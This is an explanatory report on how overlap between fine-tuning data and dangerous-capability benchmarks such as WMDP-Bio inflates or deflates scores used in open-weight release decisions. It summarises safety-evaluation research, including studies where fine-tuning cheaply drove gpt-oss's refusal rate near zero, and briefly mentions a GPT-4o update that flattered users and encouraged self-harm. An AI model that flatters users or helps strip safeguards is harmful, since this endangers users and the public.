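# Contamination between the data used to fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities and the tests that measure them

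## Why would an evaluator train a model on dangerous subjects before testing it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model to help them decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. If a developer plans to let anyone download and alter the model, an evaluator may train it further in biology or hacking, as an attacker might, before testing it.

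The fine-tuning data covers the same subjects as the test questions, and where the two overlap, the model may score well for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. But an evaluator who removes everything that resembles the test may train the model less well than an attacker would, which makes the score too low.

### Open weights

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what text it produces in response to an input. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can train it further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has about 117 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface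 (API).

A developer can correct a closed model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written, and whose downloaded copies nobody can recall. Content filters and account bans don't help either, because a person who runs a private copy can leave the filters out.

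### Fine-tuning and refusals

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of material, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies tasks and a way to grade attempts, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the better-graded ones more probable. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one. For example, a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string, so a simple program can grade it.

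Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse requests for dangerous help, but more fine-tuning undoes that training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero, while its ability on a general science test held up. Attackers with fewer resources can do much the same. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They report that the most resistance independent testers have confirmed is to several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

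### Benchmarks and release thresholds

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers often use WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Evaluators cannot test whether a model's help would make a real attack succeed, so all such scores measure dangerous capability only indirectly. Multiple-choice questions may also contain shortcuts, which are cues that let a model pick the right answer without the knowledge being tested. For example, if the correct option is usually the longest, a model can score well by preferring long options.

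Developers use thresholds to turn test scores into decisions. In OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices enough real help to create known biological threats. No single benchmark score establishes this, so OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", which are benchmark results that would suggest High capability, and compares the model's scores with those of human experts. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also asked whether the release would increase dangerous biological capability beyond what existing open models offered.

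Comparison with other models is central to the policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company sorts each model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. It can release a model that scores below the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds that score needs further analysis and approval. If a model has reached the global frontier, it falls in the top tier, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), found on December 4 that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, a day after its publication. Under a policy like this,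 a difference of a few points on a benchmark can change what a developer must do before releasing a model's weights.

### What a test of the released version misses

On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it exceeded the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The zero reflected OpenAI's refusal training rather than what the model knew.

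Elicitation is any effort to bring out the most a model can do on a task. It includes better prompts and added tools, but the main method for open-weight models is fine-tuning. In malicious fine-tuning, an evaluator imitates an attacker to estimate how dangerous a model could become at worst once released. Wallace and colleagues, whose study is the best-known example, divide malicious fine-tuning into removing refusals and training the model to be more capable in the dangerous field.

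An evaluator who trains a model on dangerous subjects before testing it wants to measure attainable capability, meaning what an attacker with a given budget, skill and data could get from the model. This depends on the attacker, so the evaluator has to specify one. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. A hobbyist with one machine would get less out of the same model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still argue for judging a release by the strongest plausible attacker, because a well-equipped team can strip the safeguards once and republish the model for ordinary users to download. They consider conventional tests of inputs and outputs a lower bound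 on a model's worst behavior, and think simulated tampering brings the evaluator closer to the upper limit.

Few developers have reported training a model on dangerous subjects before testing it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab described a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities among its tests of the open-weight model Inkling, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. DeepSeek's policy calls for testing candidate models without the safeguards of its online service. That is a weaker test than fine-tuning because removing those safeguards leaves the model's own refusals in place.

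### Why the usual separation of data is hard to keep

To get trustworthy scores, machine learning researchers have long been expected to divide the available items into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the test set for the final measurement.

Evaluators keep the training set separate from the test because a model can memorize answers. They use a validation set to avoid reporting a score that is high only by luck. If a model's true success rate is 50% and the test has 100 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 5 points either way. A researcher who saves 20 versions of the model during training and reports the highest test score among them would on average report about 59%, if the errors were independent and no version were really better than another. Versions from one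 training run resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. Choosing the version by its validation score and then running the test once removes this upward bias. The evaluators in the hacking half of the gpt-oss study followed this procedure. They trained on easier CTFs, used a separate public collection to decide when to stop, and kept professional-level challenges for the end.

In most machine learning, randomly dividing the data into training and test sets is enough, because the researcher only wants to know how the model will do on more items from the same pool. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know what the model could do outside that pool, but training and testing it call for similar material. To imitate an attacker faithfully, the evaluator has to train on material as close as possible to the intended harm, and the people who write the test try to get as close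 to that harm as they can. Both end up with the same published laboratory protocols, the same hacking competitions and quite possibly the same few experts. Good material is also scarce. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as relatively small in scale, even though they merged public, internal and artificially generated sources. A ready-made public benchmark is therefore tempting as training material, but training on it makes it much less useful as a test.

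Overlap, in the broad sense, is any relation between training material and a test item that could help the model answer the item. Some overlap is legitimate. Suppose a baking test asks why a loaf that rose quickly in a hot kitchen then collapsed in the oven. A model trained on a textbook chapter about fermentation is more likely to explain that the dough rose for too long, and it will also give better advice about other loaves. A model trained on this exact question and its answer might answer correctly and still be useless to a baker. Contamination is this second kind of overlap, which raises the test score by more than it raises the capability the test is meant to measure.

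An evaluator can defend against contamination by searching the training data for material that overlaps with test items and removing it, which is called decontamination. The evaluator can also write a test set, leave it unpublished, and keep it out of all training and tuning. This protects against copied items, but the questions can still share a source or style with the training material.

### Two errors that can cancel

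The effect of all this on a score comes down to a small piece of arithmetic. Call the score that the evaluator's fine-tuned model would earn without any contamination its clean score. Inflation is the part of the measured score that comes from contamination, so it equals the measured score minus the clean score. Shortfall is the amount by which the score lies below attainable capability because the evaluator's training was weaker than the attacker's. It equals the score that attainable capability would earn minus the clean score. Subtracting one from the other removes the clean score, and, chance error aside, leaves

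**measured score − score that attainable capability would earn = inflation − shortfall.**

The evaluator observes only the first of these four quantities. The invented figures below, in points out of 100, describe four evaluations with the same measured score of 55.

| Situation | Clean score | Inflation | Shortfall | Measured score | Score attainable capability would earn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
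| Neither error | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Both errors, equal in size | 45 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Inflation only | 45 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Shortfall only | 55 | 0 | 10 | 55 | 65 |

If an evaluator trains a model too weakly and also leaks part of the test to it, the first error lowers the score and the second raises it. When the two effects are equal, the score is correct by accident and looks exactly like one from a sound study. A plausible score is therefore no evidence that either error is absent. There is also no reason to expect the effects to be equal, since the inflation depends on what the training data share with the test, and the shortfall depends on how the evaluator's effort compares with an attacker's.

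Repairing one error can expose or enlarge the other. If the evaluator with two equal errors removes the leaked items and changes nothing else, the measured score drops to 45 and becomes less accurate. If the evaluator also removes material that an attacker would have learned from, the shortfall grows, which is why evaluators disagree about how much to exclude. The outside reviewers' recommendations for the gpt-oss study addressed both errors. In response, OpenAI added training data on correcting faulty laboratory protocols and built a new, uncontaminated test of the same skill.

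### What each error costs

Suppose a developer withholds any model that scores 50 or more. In the table's case of inflation alone, it would withhold a model whose attainable capability is worth only 45. This would hurt people including researchers who need direct access to the parameters, hospitals or firms whose data cannot leave the premises, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and security teams that want to run a model on their own machines. The developer could still offer limited access. Tse and colleagues describe intermediate forms of release, such as access for vetted researchers, and cite GLM-5.3, whose developer let selected security partners examine it before opening an API and finally publishing the weights. A developer that has been too cautious can also release the model later.

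If the threshold is 60, then in the case of shortfall alone, the developer would publish a model that scores 55 in its own tests but 65 in an attacker's hands. The developer cannot undo the release, and better fine-tuning methods and data may keep increasing the capability that attackers can get from the same model.

Although only one of these mistakes is permanent, inflation is an unreliable safety margin because its size is unknown, differs from one model and test to the next, and may be smaller than the shortfall it is supposed to offset. Tse and colleagues do recommend a margin, with developers of open-weight models acting at lower levels of measured capability than developers of closed ones. A developer can state how far it has lowered its threshold and defend that choice.

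Inflated scores can even lead to the release of a dangerous model. Under a rule like DeepSeek's, a new model can be released after routine checks if it scores below the strongest existing open-weight model. If contamination has raised the existing model's score, a new model with an uncontaminated score can fall below it despite being more dangerous.

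## What counts as overlap between training data and a test item?

Training material can overlap with a test question in many ways, from containing the question to covering the same subject. Evaluators disagree about where contamination begins, partly because they use scores to support different claims. Overlap matters for a dangerous-capability score when it helps the model more on the test than on a real task.

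The kinds of overlap are easier to compare with a question about paper chromatography, a school experiment. A student puts a spot of dye near the bottom of a strip of paper and stands the strip in shallow water. The water climbs the paper and separates the dye's ingredients by carrying them upward at different speeds.

> A student draws the starting line for paper chromatography with a washable felt-tip pen instead of a pencil. What is likely to go wrong?
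>
> A. The water will stop at the line.
> B. The ink will dissolve and travel up the paper along with the sample.
> C. The paper will tear.
> D. The sample will evaporate.

The correct answer is B. In the real task, a teacher might report that a blue streak rises from the starting line on every strip, even one with no sample, and ask why. A model that understands the experiment should identify the ink in the line as the likely cause.

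| Relation to the test question | Training example |
|---|---|
| The same item with its answer | The question above, its four options and "Answer: B" |
| A paraphrase or translation | "Don't mark the baseline in felt-tip, or the ink will run up the strip with your dye", or the whole question in Spanish |
| The document behind the question | The page of a laboratory manual from which the author took the question |
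| The same fact from an independent source | A forensic handbook's advice to use pencil when separating inks, because a pen line would run too |
| Another question from the same benchmark | "A strip comes out blank and the water has turned green. What went wrong?" (The spot was below the surface of the water.) |
| The same format | A four-option question about the capital of Australia |
| The same subject | A textbook chapter on why some substances dissolve in water |

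### Copies and rewordings

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example an exact duplicate if it contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. Suppose a model trains on an exact duplicate of a multiple-choice question about ink, including the answer, "B". The model may learn the fact about ink in the correct option and use it to help a teacher, but its score would rise just as much if it learned only to produce "B" whenever it saw that question.

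Developers can train on copies of test items by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found that the part used for reinforcement learning contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers also report scores. The developers have since fixed the error.

Unpublished items can leak too. In *Task Contamination* (2024), Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 models did remarkably well on a dataset released after their training cutoff. The dataset's creators had already tested GPT-3 models on it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those inputs to update the models.

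A paraphrase keeps the model from relying on a link between particular words and a letter. The model has to learn that the ink dissolves and travels, and could then use that to explain the teacher's blue streak. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. In one pair they found, the test item required a program that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does the same thing. Their definition also covers training examples that pose a more general problem whose solution also solves the test item.

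A translation is harder to spot because it may share no words with the original. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a check in two languages for this reason. The training data included the English originals of its questions, so the researchers also compared those originals with their English tests.

Training on a paraphrase of a test item can teach a model something real and still inflate its score, because a test covers only a sample of its subject. Suppose a model knows 4,000 of a subject's 10,000 equally important facts, and a test covers 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random. The model should score about 40%. If training then teaches it exactly the 100 tested facts, its score will rise to 100%, but it will have learned only about 60 new facts, which raises its knowledge of the subject from 40% to about 40.6%.

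### Source documents and independent sources

The chromatography question comes from a page in a laboratory manual that also explains how far above the water to place the spot and when to take the strip out. A model trained on this page can learn the tested fact along with the rest of the procedure, which makes it more useful to the teacher than a model trained on a paraphrase of the question. It still has an advantage on the test that it won't have elsewhere, because it trained on the question's source.

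The invented subject shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose each of the 100 test questions comes from a different document containing 20 facts, and no fact appears in more than one document. Training on all the documents covers 2,000 facts, of which the model already knew about 800. It now knows about 5,200 facts, or 52% of the subject, but scores 100%. If the evaluator had instead picked 2,000 facts without regard to the test, the model would also know 52% of the subject but would score about 52%. The model learns the same amount either way, but the link between the documents and the test inflates its score by about 48 points.

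The forensic handbook contains the same fact about ink, but the question's author never used it. If an evaluator included the handbook in a general collection on chromatography, the gain is legitimate. If the evaluator chose it by searching for a text that answers each test question, the effect is the same as training on the source documents. The text could be identical in both cases, so judging the overlap requires knowing why the evaluator chose it.

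### WMDP-Bio and its "forget" corpus

WMDP-Bio is a hard case because its creators also assembled a collection of papers that looks like ideal training material and includes papers the questions were based on. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test as part of a larger benchmark that also covers cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the writers asked about knowledge close to the hazard, such as a precursor to it, and removed questions that experts considered sensitive.

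The first version had 1,520 biology questions. In April 2024 the maintainers removed some that had too little potential for misuse, according to the project description mirrored on ecosyste.ms. That left 1,273. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used these to study whether removing biological material from pretraining data makes open-weight models safer.

Li and colleagues also wanted to support research on unlearning, training that removes chosen knowledge from a model. Unlearning methods need examples of what to remove and what to keep, so the team assembled two collections of papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. The "forget" corpus covers the test's subjects, and the "retain" corpus covers general biology. The retain corpus omits every paper in the forget corpus and uses keyword filtering to exclude the test's topics.

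Li and colleagues say in their main text that the forget corpus consists of relevant papers "used to generate questions in WMDP-Bio", but in their appendix they say only that it "includes" such papers. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in the corpus, which matches the roughly 24,500 entries listed on the *WMDP Benchmark* page of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which led the project. If each of the 1,273 questions came from a single paper, source papers would make up at most about 5% of the corpus, and the rest would be related papers.

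This overlap is useful for unlearning, because removing knowledge of the papers' contents from a model should lower its test score. But if an evaluator fine-tunes a model on the forget corpus and then tests it on WMDP-Bio, some of the questions come from papers the model was just trained on. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models this way to imitate an attacker, using two passes through the corpus, or 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.

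They note that Li and colleagues did not publish which question came from which paper, so an evaluator can't simply report separate scores for questions with and without a source in the corpus. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped create the benchmark, shares the corpus with researchers who apply for it. Those researchers could search it for the likely source of each question, but this would take a lot of work and leave some doubtful matches.

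An attacker could read the same papers, so what a model learns from them is part of the capability an attacker could attain. But the test questions were chosen from these papers, and a real project would raise problems that were not. A higher WMDP-Bio score after training on the corpus is therefore good evidence that the model learned from it, but probably overstates how much the model's knowledge of the wider subject has improved.

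A low score after the same training is easier to interpret than a high one. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on the test's subjects from a model's pretraining data, and the model still did poorly on WMDP-Bio after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the forget corpus. Contamination can't explain this result, because training on the source papers would tend to raise the score. The score could still understate what the model can do, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might have extracted more.

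The benchmark's cybersecurity corpus has a looser connection to its questions. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, with keywords such as "network sniffing", and had a language model keep only the most relevant passages. The corpus and the questions share a subject. They may also share particular facts or even items, but this method doesn't ensure that they do.

### Other questions by the same authors

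Evaluators often train a model on one part of a benchmark and test it on another. The model never trains on the test items, but both parts have the same authors and similar sources. It can learn from the question about the blank strip that the spot must sit above the water, which is useful in a real laboratory. It can also learn which mistakes the authors like to ask about and how they write wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest option, compared with 25% for random guessing. Training on half of the questions could teach a model this shortcut and raise its score on the other half, but the shortcut won't help the teacher, whose problem has no answer options.

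Spiesberger and colleagues call an improvement "shallow generalization" if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They mostly saw this pattern when they trained models on duplicates of half a benchmark. Their evidence is weaker for related benchmarks than for unseen items, because one related benchmark was so hard that the model scored near chance, and another tested science instead of logic.

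Two parts of one collection may also contain the same material. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 175 of the 450 questions in a logic test shared a run of 13 words with the training data, because both came from the same pool. The researchers' original script checked the other sources but skipped that pool because they assumed it was used only for testing. Even without such copies, the held-out part of a dataset is not an independent test for a model trained on the rest. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a model that screens prompts for attacks, notes this about one of its own datasets.

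Keeping questions private doesn't remove this kind of overlap. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. The models they tested scored about the same on the private and public questions, which supports using the public ones as a proxy for the private ones. But if an evaluator fine-tuned a model on the public questions, the private ones would no longer be an independent check, because the same project produced both, possibly from the same papers.

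### The same format or the same subject

Training on the question about Australia's capital can make the model answer with a single letter, though it adds no knowledge of chromatography. If the model could already answer the question about the ink, but in a form the grading program couldn't read, its score will rise while its ability to help the teacher stays the same, and the new score may be more accurate than the old one.

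Li and Flanigan use the term "task contamination" when a model has trained on examples of the same task as the test, even if none of them is a test item. They were examining claims that language models could perform tasks after seeing few or no examples, which earlier practice undermines. An evaluator who imitates an attacker isn't making that claim, and attackers can train on practice questions too, so practice is a problem only if it helps with the test more than with the attack.

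The chapter on solubility doesn't mention pens, but the model could learn from it that water carries along whatever dissolves in it, and then work out both the answer to the test question and the cause of the teacher's blue streak. This gain should carry over to real tasks, though it may do little for the test score. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on the most similar non-duplicate texts barely changed accuracy on one benchmark of reasoning problems.

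Evaluators have to distinguish training on a related skill from training on a leaked test item. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, a paper on choosing mixtures of training tasks. Some of their training tasks exercise multi-step reasoning, and so does BBH, a benchmark they used to test their models. They consider this overlap normal, because a model can practice a skill without having seen the test questions.

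They also compared about six million training examples with their tests and found no exact copies, but 20.8% of the items in one set of hard math problems shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with the training data. They treat these matches as cases to inspect, because standard phrases and formulas recur in unrelated problems. Laboratory manuals would also share standard phrases. Many probably tell students doing paper chromatography to let the water rise until it is about a centimeter from the top of the paper.

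### Leakage without overlapping training text

A test can influence a model even if the training data contain nothing related to the test's questions. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes ten models on different mixtures of textbooks and keeps the one that scores highest on a test that includes the chromatography question. None of the models trained on the question, but it affected which one the evaluator kept. This is called tuning on the test, and it also happens when an evaluator uses test scores to choose a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), a learning rate or the wording of a prompt.

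Some of the resulting advantage is luck, which grows with the number of versions compared and disappears on a new test. The evaluator may also have found settings that suit the test's topics, such as a mixture with many school manuals for a test based on school manuals, and these help only with similar tasks. Other settings are better in general, and an attacker would look for those too, so the improvement they bring is part of the capability an attacker could attain. The evaluator can find them with a validation set instead of the test.

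O'Brien and colleagues openly tuned their training toward WMDP-Bio. They trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50% on the public test, and to help it get there they used a higher proportion of scientific text than the recipe they were following. This was reasonable for comparing that model with filtered ones, because filtering can't show an effect if the unfiltered model also lacks the relevant knowledge. But the 50% would be a poor estimate of what the same amount of ordinary training achieves.

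Automated methods for selecting training data can also fit the training set to the test. LESS, for example, selects training examples that would change the model's parameters in a similar way to examples from a target benchmark. If those target examples are test items, they shape the training set even when no sentence appears in both. This doesn't guarantee a higher score. When Chanda and colleagues compared LESS with their own method, a mixture they chose without any benchmark data beat LESS in all 36 comparisons.

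A model with a search tool may also look up answers during the test. Anyone can download the WMDP questions with their answers, and many CTFs have published walkthroughs. If the model finds the answer key to the chromatography question, its score doesn't show how it would handle the teacher's problem, which has no key. If it finds the laboratory manual, it could do the same when helping the teacher, and an attacker's copy could search the same way. An evaluator can block pages that contain answers and leave general reference material available.

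O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget corpus, had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each, and tested their models with and without the abstract. Models with little biological knowledge of their own still did well when they had the abstract. This is a real capability for an attacker with internet access, but the task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers had already found the right document.

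## How much does overlap raise a score?

Researchers measure inflation by putting test items into a model's training data and comparing its score with that of a model that didn't train on them. The increases have ranged from nothing to about 70 points out of 100, depending mainly on how often the model trained on each item, how closely the wording matched the test, and what training followed. Nearly all of these experiments used general tests of mathematics, programming or knowledge, and models much smaller than the ones evaluators worry about most.

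### Fine-tuning on test items

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to reword the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, then fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on the reworded questions for 16 passes. Its accuracy on the original test rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same method raised the model's score from 28.7% to 95.3%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, it raised the score of a related model, CodeLlama 13B, from 36.0% to 81.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 67.0% on HumanEval, and the fine-tuned models roughly matched it on the other two tests.

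Even training on solutions written in C, a different programming language, raised CodeLlama's score to 48.2%. The text-matching filters that developers commonly use also failed to detect the rewordings.

These figures are close to a worst case, because each model was fine-tuned on a version of the whole test. Yang and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the originals rather than with models fine-tuned on other questions, so some of the increase may come from practice with the test's format.

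Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models Is (Too) Easy*, made a cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned five small models on ordinary instructions mixed with half of the items from each of four tests: GSM8K, part of MMLU, a school science test and a test of common misconceptions. The models trained on the leaked half either once or five times, so it made up about 2% or 10% of the training data. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the instructions alone. The averages for the five models are:

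| Test items in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the leaked half | Accuracy on the unleaked half |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| Exact copies, once | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Exact copies, five times | 86.8% | 58.9% |
| Reworded items, once | 60.8% | 56.5% |
| Reworded items, five times | 64.1% | 56.5% |

Dekoninck and colleagues report that five exposures to exact copies of half the test items raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on the leaked half and 9 on the other, which they write as "36%" and "9%". The relative increase on the leaked half was about 70%. Rewording the items cut the gains to between 10 and 13 points on the leaked half and 7 on the unleaked half.

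Exposing the models to the leaked items five times instead of once raised scores further only on those items. Any benefit that carried over to the unleaked half came from the first exposure. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. After five exposures to exact copies, Mistral 7B rose from 41% to 95% on the leaked half, while Phi-3-small rose from 62% to 78%.

Contamination can also raise the scores of models trained to reason at length before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked answers from a stronger model. Including answers to half of the questions in six math and science tests raised Qwen's average score from 38.4% to 47.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 33.3% to 40.7%.

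Reinforcement learning on test questions did not raise the score. After clean supervised fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues rewarded the Qwen model for correct attempts at both the leaked questions and others. It averaged 39.7%, while a model that practiced only on the other questions averaged 40.5%. The model never trained on worked solutions to the leaked questions, which may explain why its score didn't rise. But the runs were short, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator can safely include test challenges in a long run.

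### Semantic duplicates

Removing exact copies may leave semantic duplicates in the data. Spiesberger and colleagues measured their effect on scores for ZebraLogic and two other tests. MuSR tests multistep reasoning about stories, and MBPP tests the writing of short Python programs. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on either exact copies or generated duplicates of half of each test. They made the MuSR and ZebraLogic duplicates in several ways, so the table gives ranges for those duplicates.

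| Test | Before fine-tuning | After exact copies: leaked / unleaked half | After semantic duplicates: leaked / unleaked half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, the duplicates worked as well as exact copies, raising scores on both halves of the test by about 20 points. On ZebraLogic they barely helped, and duplicates made by one method lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that their changes to the puzzles also changed the reasoning in the training answers too much. The ZebraLogic figures are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test.

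Some of these gains may reflect real skill. After training on the MBPP duplicates, the model also improved on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least part of what it learned was useful for other programming tasks. There was no such sign for MuSR, but the related test was probably so hard for Olmo 3 that a modest improvement wouldn't have shown up.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They then trained three models for ten passes on 10,000 fine-tuning examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. These models scored 13 to 17 points higher than models trained on clean data on the leaked items, and 10 to 11 points higher on the unleaked ones. The result is weakest for Olmo 3, which had no advantage on unleaked items after five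 passes. Part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

This dose may be unrealistic for other subjects. Many people have written solutions to the simple programming tasks in MBPP, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Specialist biology questions probably have few duplicates in general text too, but they may have many more in a dataset that an evaluator assembled on exactly the same subject.

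### Why unleaked items are a poor baseline

When evaluators discover a leak, they often report the score on the remaining items as the clean result. This works only if the leak did not affect the model's performance on those items.

Suppose a developer withholds any model that scores 54% or more on a test, and that 30% of the items leaked into the fine-tuning data. The model answers 80% of the leaked items correctly and 45% of the others. Its score is

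**0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 45% = 24% + 31.5% = 55.5%,**

which crosses the threshold. If the evaluator drops the leaked items, the score falls to 45%, and the inflation appears to be 10.5 points.

Now suppose that a model fine-tuned in the same way, but without the leaked items, would have scored 38% on both groups. Training on the leaked items then raised accuracy on the leaked group by 42 points and on the other group by 7, so the total effect is

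**0.30 × 42 + 0.70 × 7 = 17.5 points.**

Training on the leaked items also raised the score on the unleaked items by 7 points, which the evaluator's comparison misses. If this gain came from knowledge that would be equally useful outside the test, it is not inflation, and the estimate of 10.5 points is right. Otherwise, the estimate is too low, and the "clean" score of 45% is 7 points too high. The evaluator needs a model trained without the leaked items to measure this gain, and a separate test to find out whether it represents real capability.

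Contamination can also raise scores on unleaked questions, so using those scores as a baseline can understate its effect. After five exposures to exact copies of the leaked half, Dekoninck and colleagues' models averaged 72.9% on the two halves together and 58.9% on the unleaked half, which suggests an effect of 14 points. The comparison models averaged 50.4%, so the full effect was about 22.5 points. In the MuSR experiment, scores on the leaked and unleaked halves both rose by about 20 points and ended up within a point of each other, so an evaluator who compared only those two scores would have seen no sign of contamination.

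The comparison can also overstate the effect of a leak, because items don't leak at random. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. A model would have done better on those problems even without the duplicates, so part of the gap between leaked and unleaked items would be due to difficulty.

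### Copies in the pretraining data

An open-weight model may have trained on test items before an evaluator receives it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. The test is a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed near that of a model trained on none. At around 100 copies, it rose sharply to its maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text.

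The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. The larger models in the fine-tuning experiments benefited from reworded items, but they could already solve some problems of the same kind. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were so small that they could hardly solve any, so the results are weak evidence of what a capable model would learn from the same copies.

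Accuracy can also stay flat while a model is beginning to memorize the test. The researchers extrapolated that, for almost all of the models, training on even one copy of the test made the solutions more predictable than any amount of training on clean data would have. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not trained on the test.

Randomness in the models' word choices disrupted their recall of the solutions. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the accuracy of lightly contaminated models but cut that of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions suffered most, since a single wrong word can disrupt recall of the rest. Memory should therefore inflate scores more easily on multiple-choice questions, or on CTFs with a short flag, than on questions that require a long laboratory procedure.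 However, a capable model may need to remember only the key step and could work out the rest.

Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. So did supervised fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems, if the model had seen more than about 10 copies of the test. Fine-tuning made those models better at new problems, but they forgot enough of the memorized solutions that they predicted the test's reference solutions less well overall.

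At a lower dose, fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of existing Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For half of the models, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests. These models' scores rose sharply at first, but their advantage over the clean models had nearly disappeared by the end of the 25 billion tokens.

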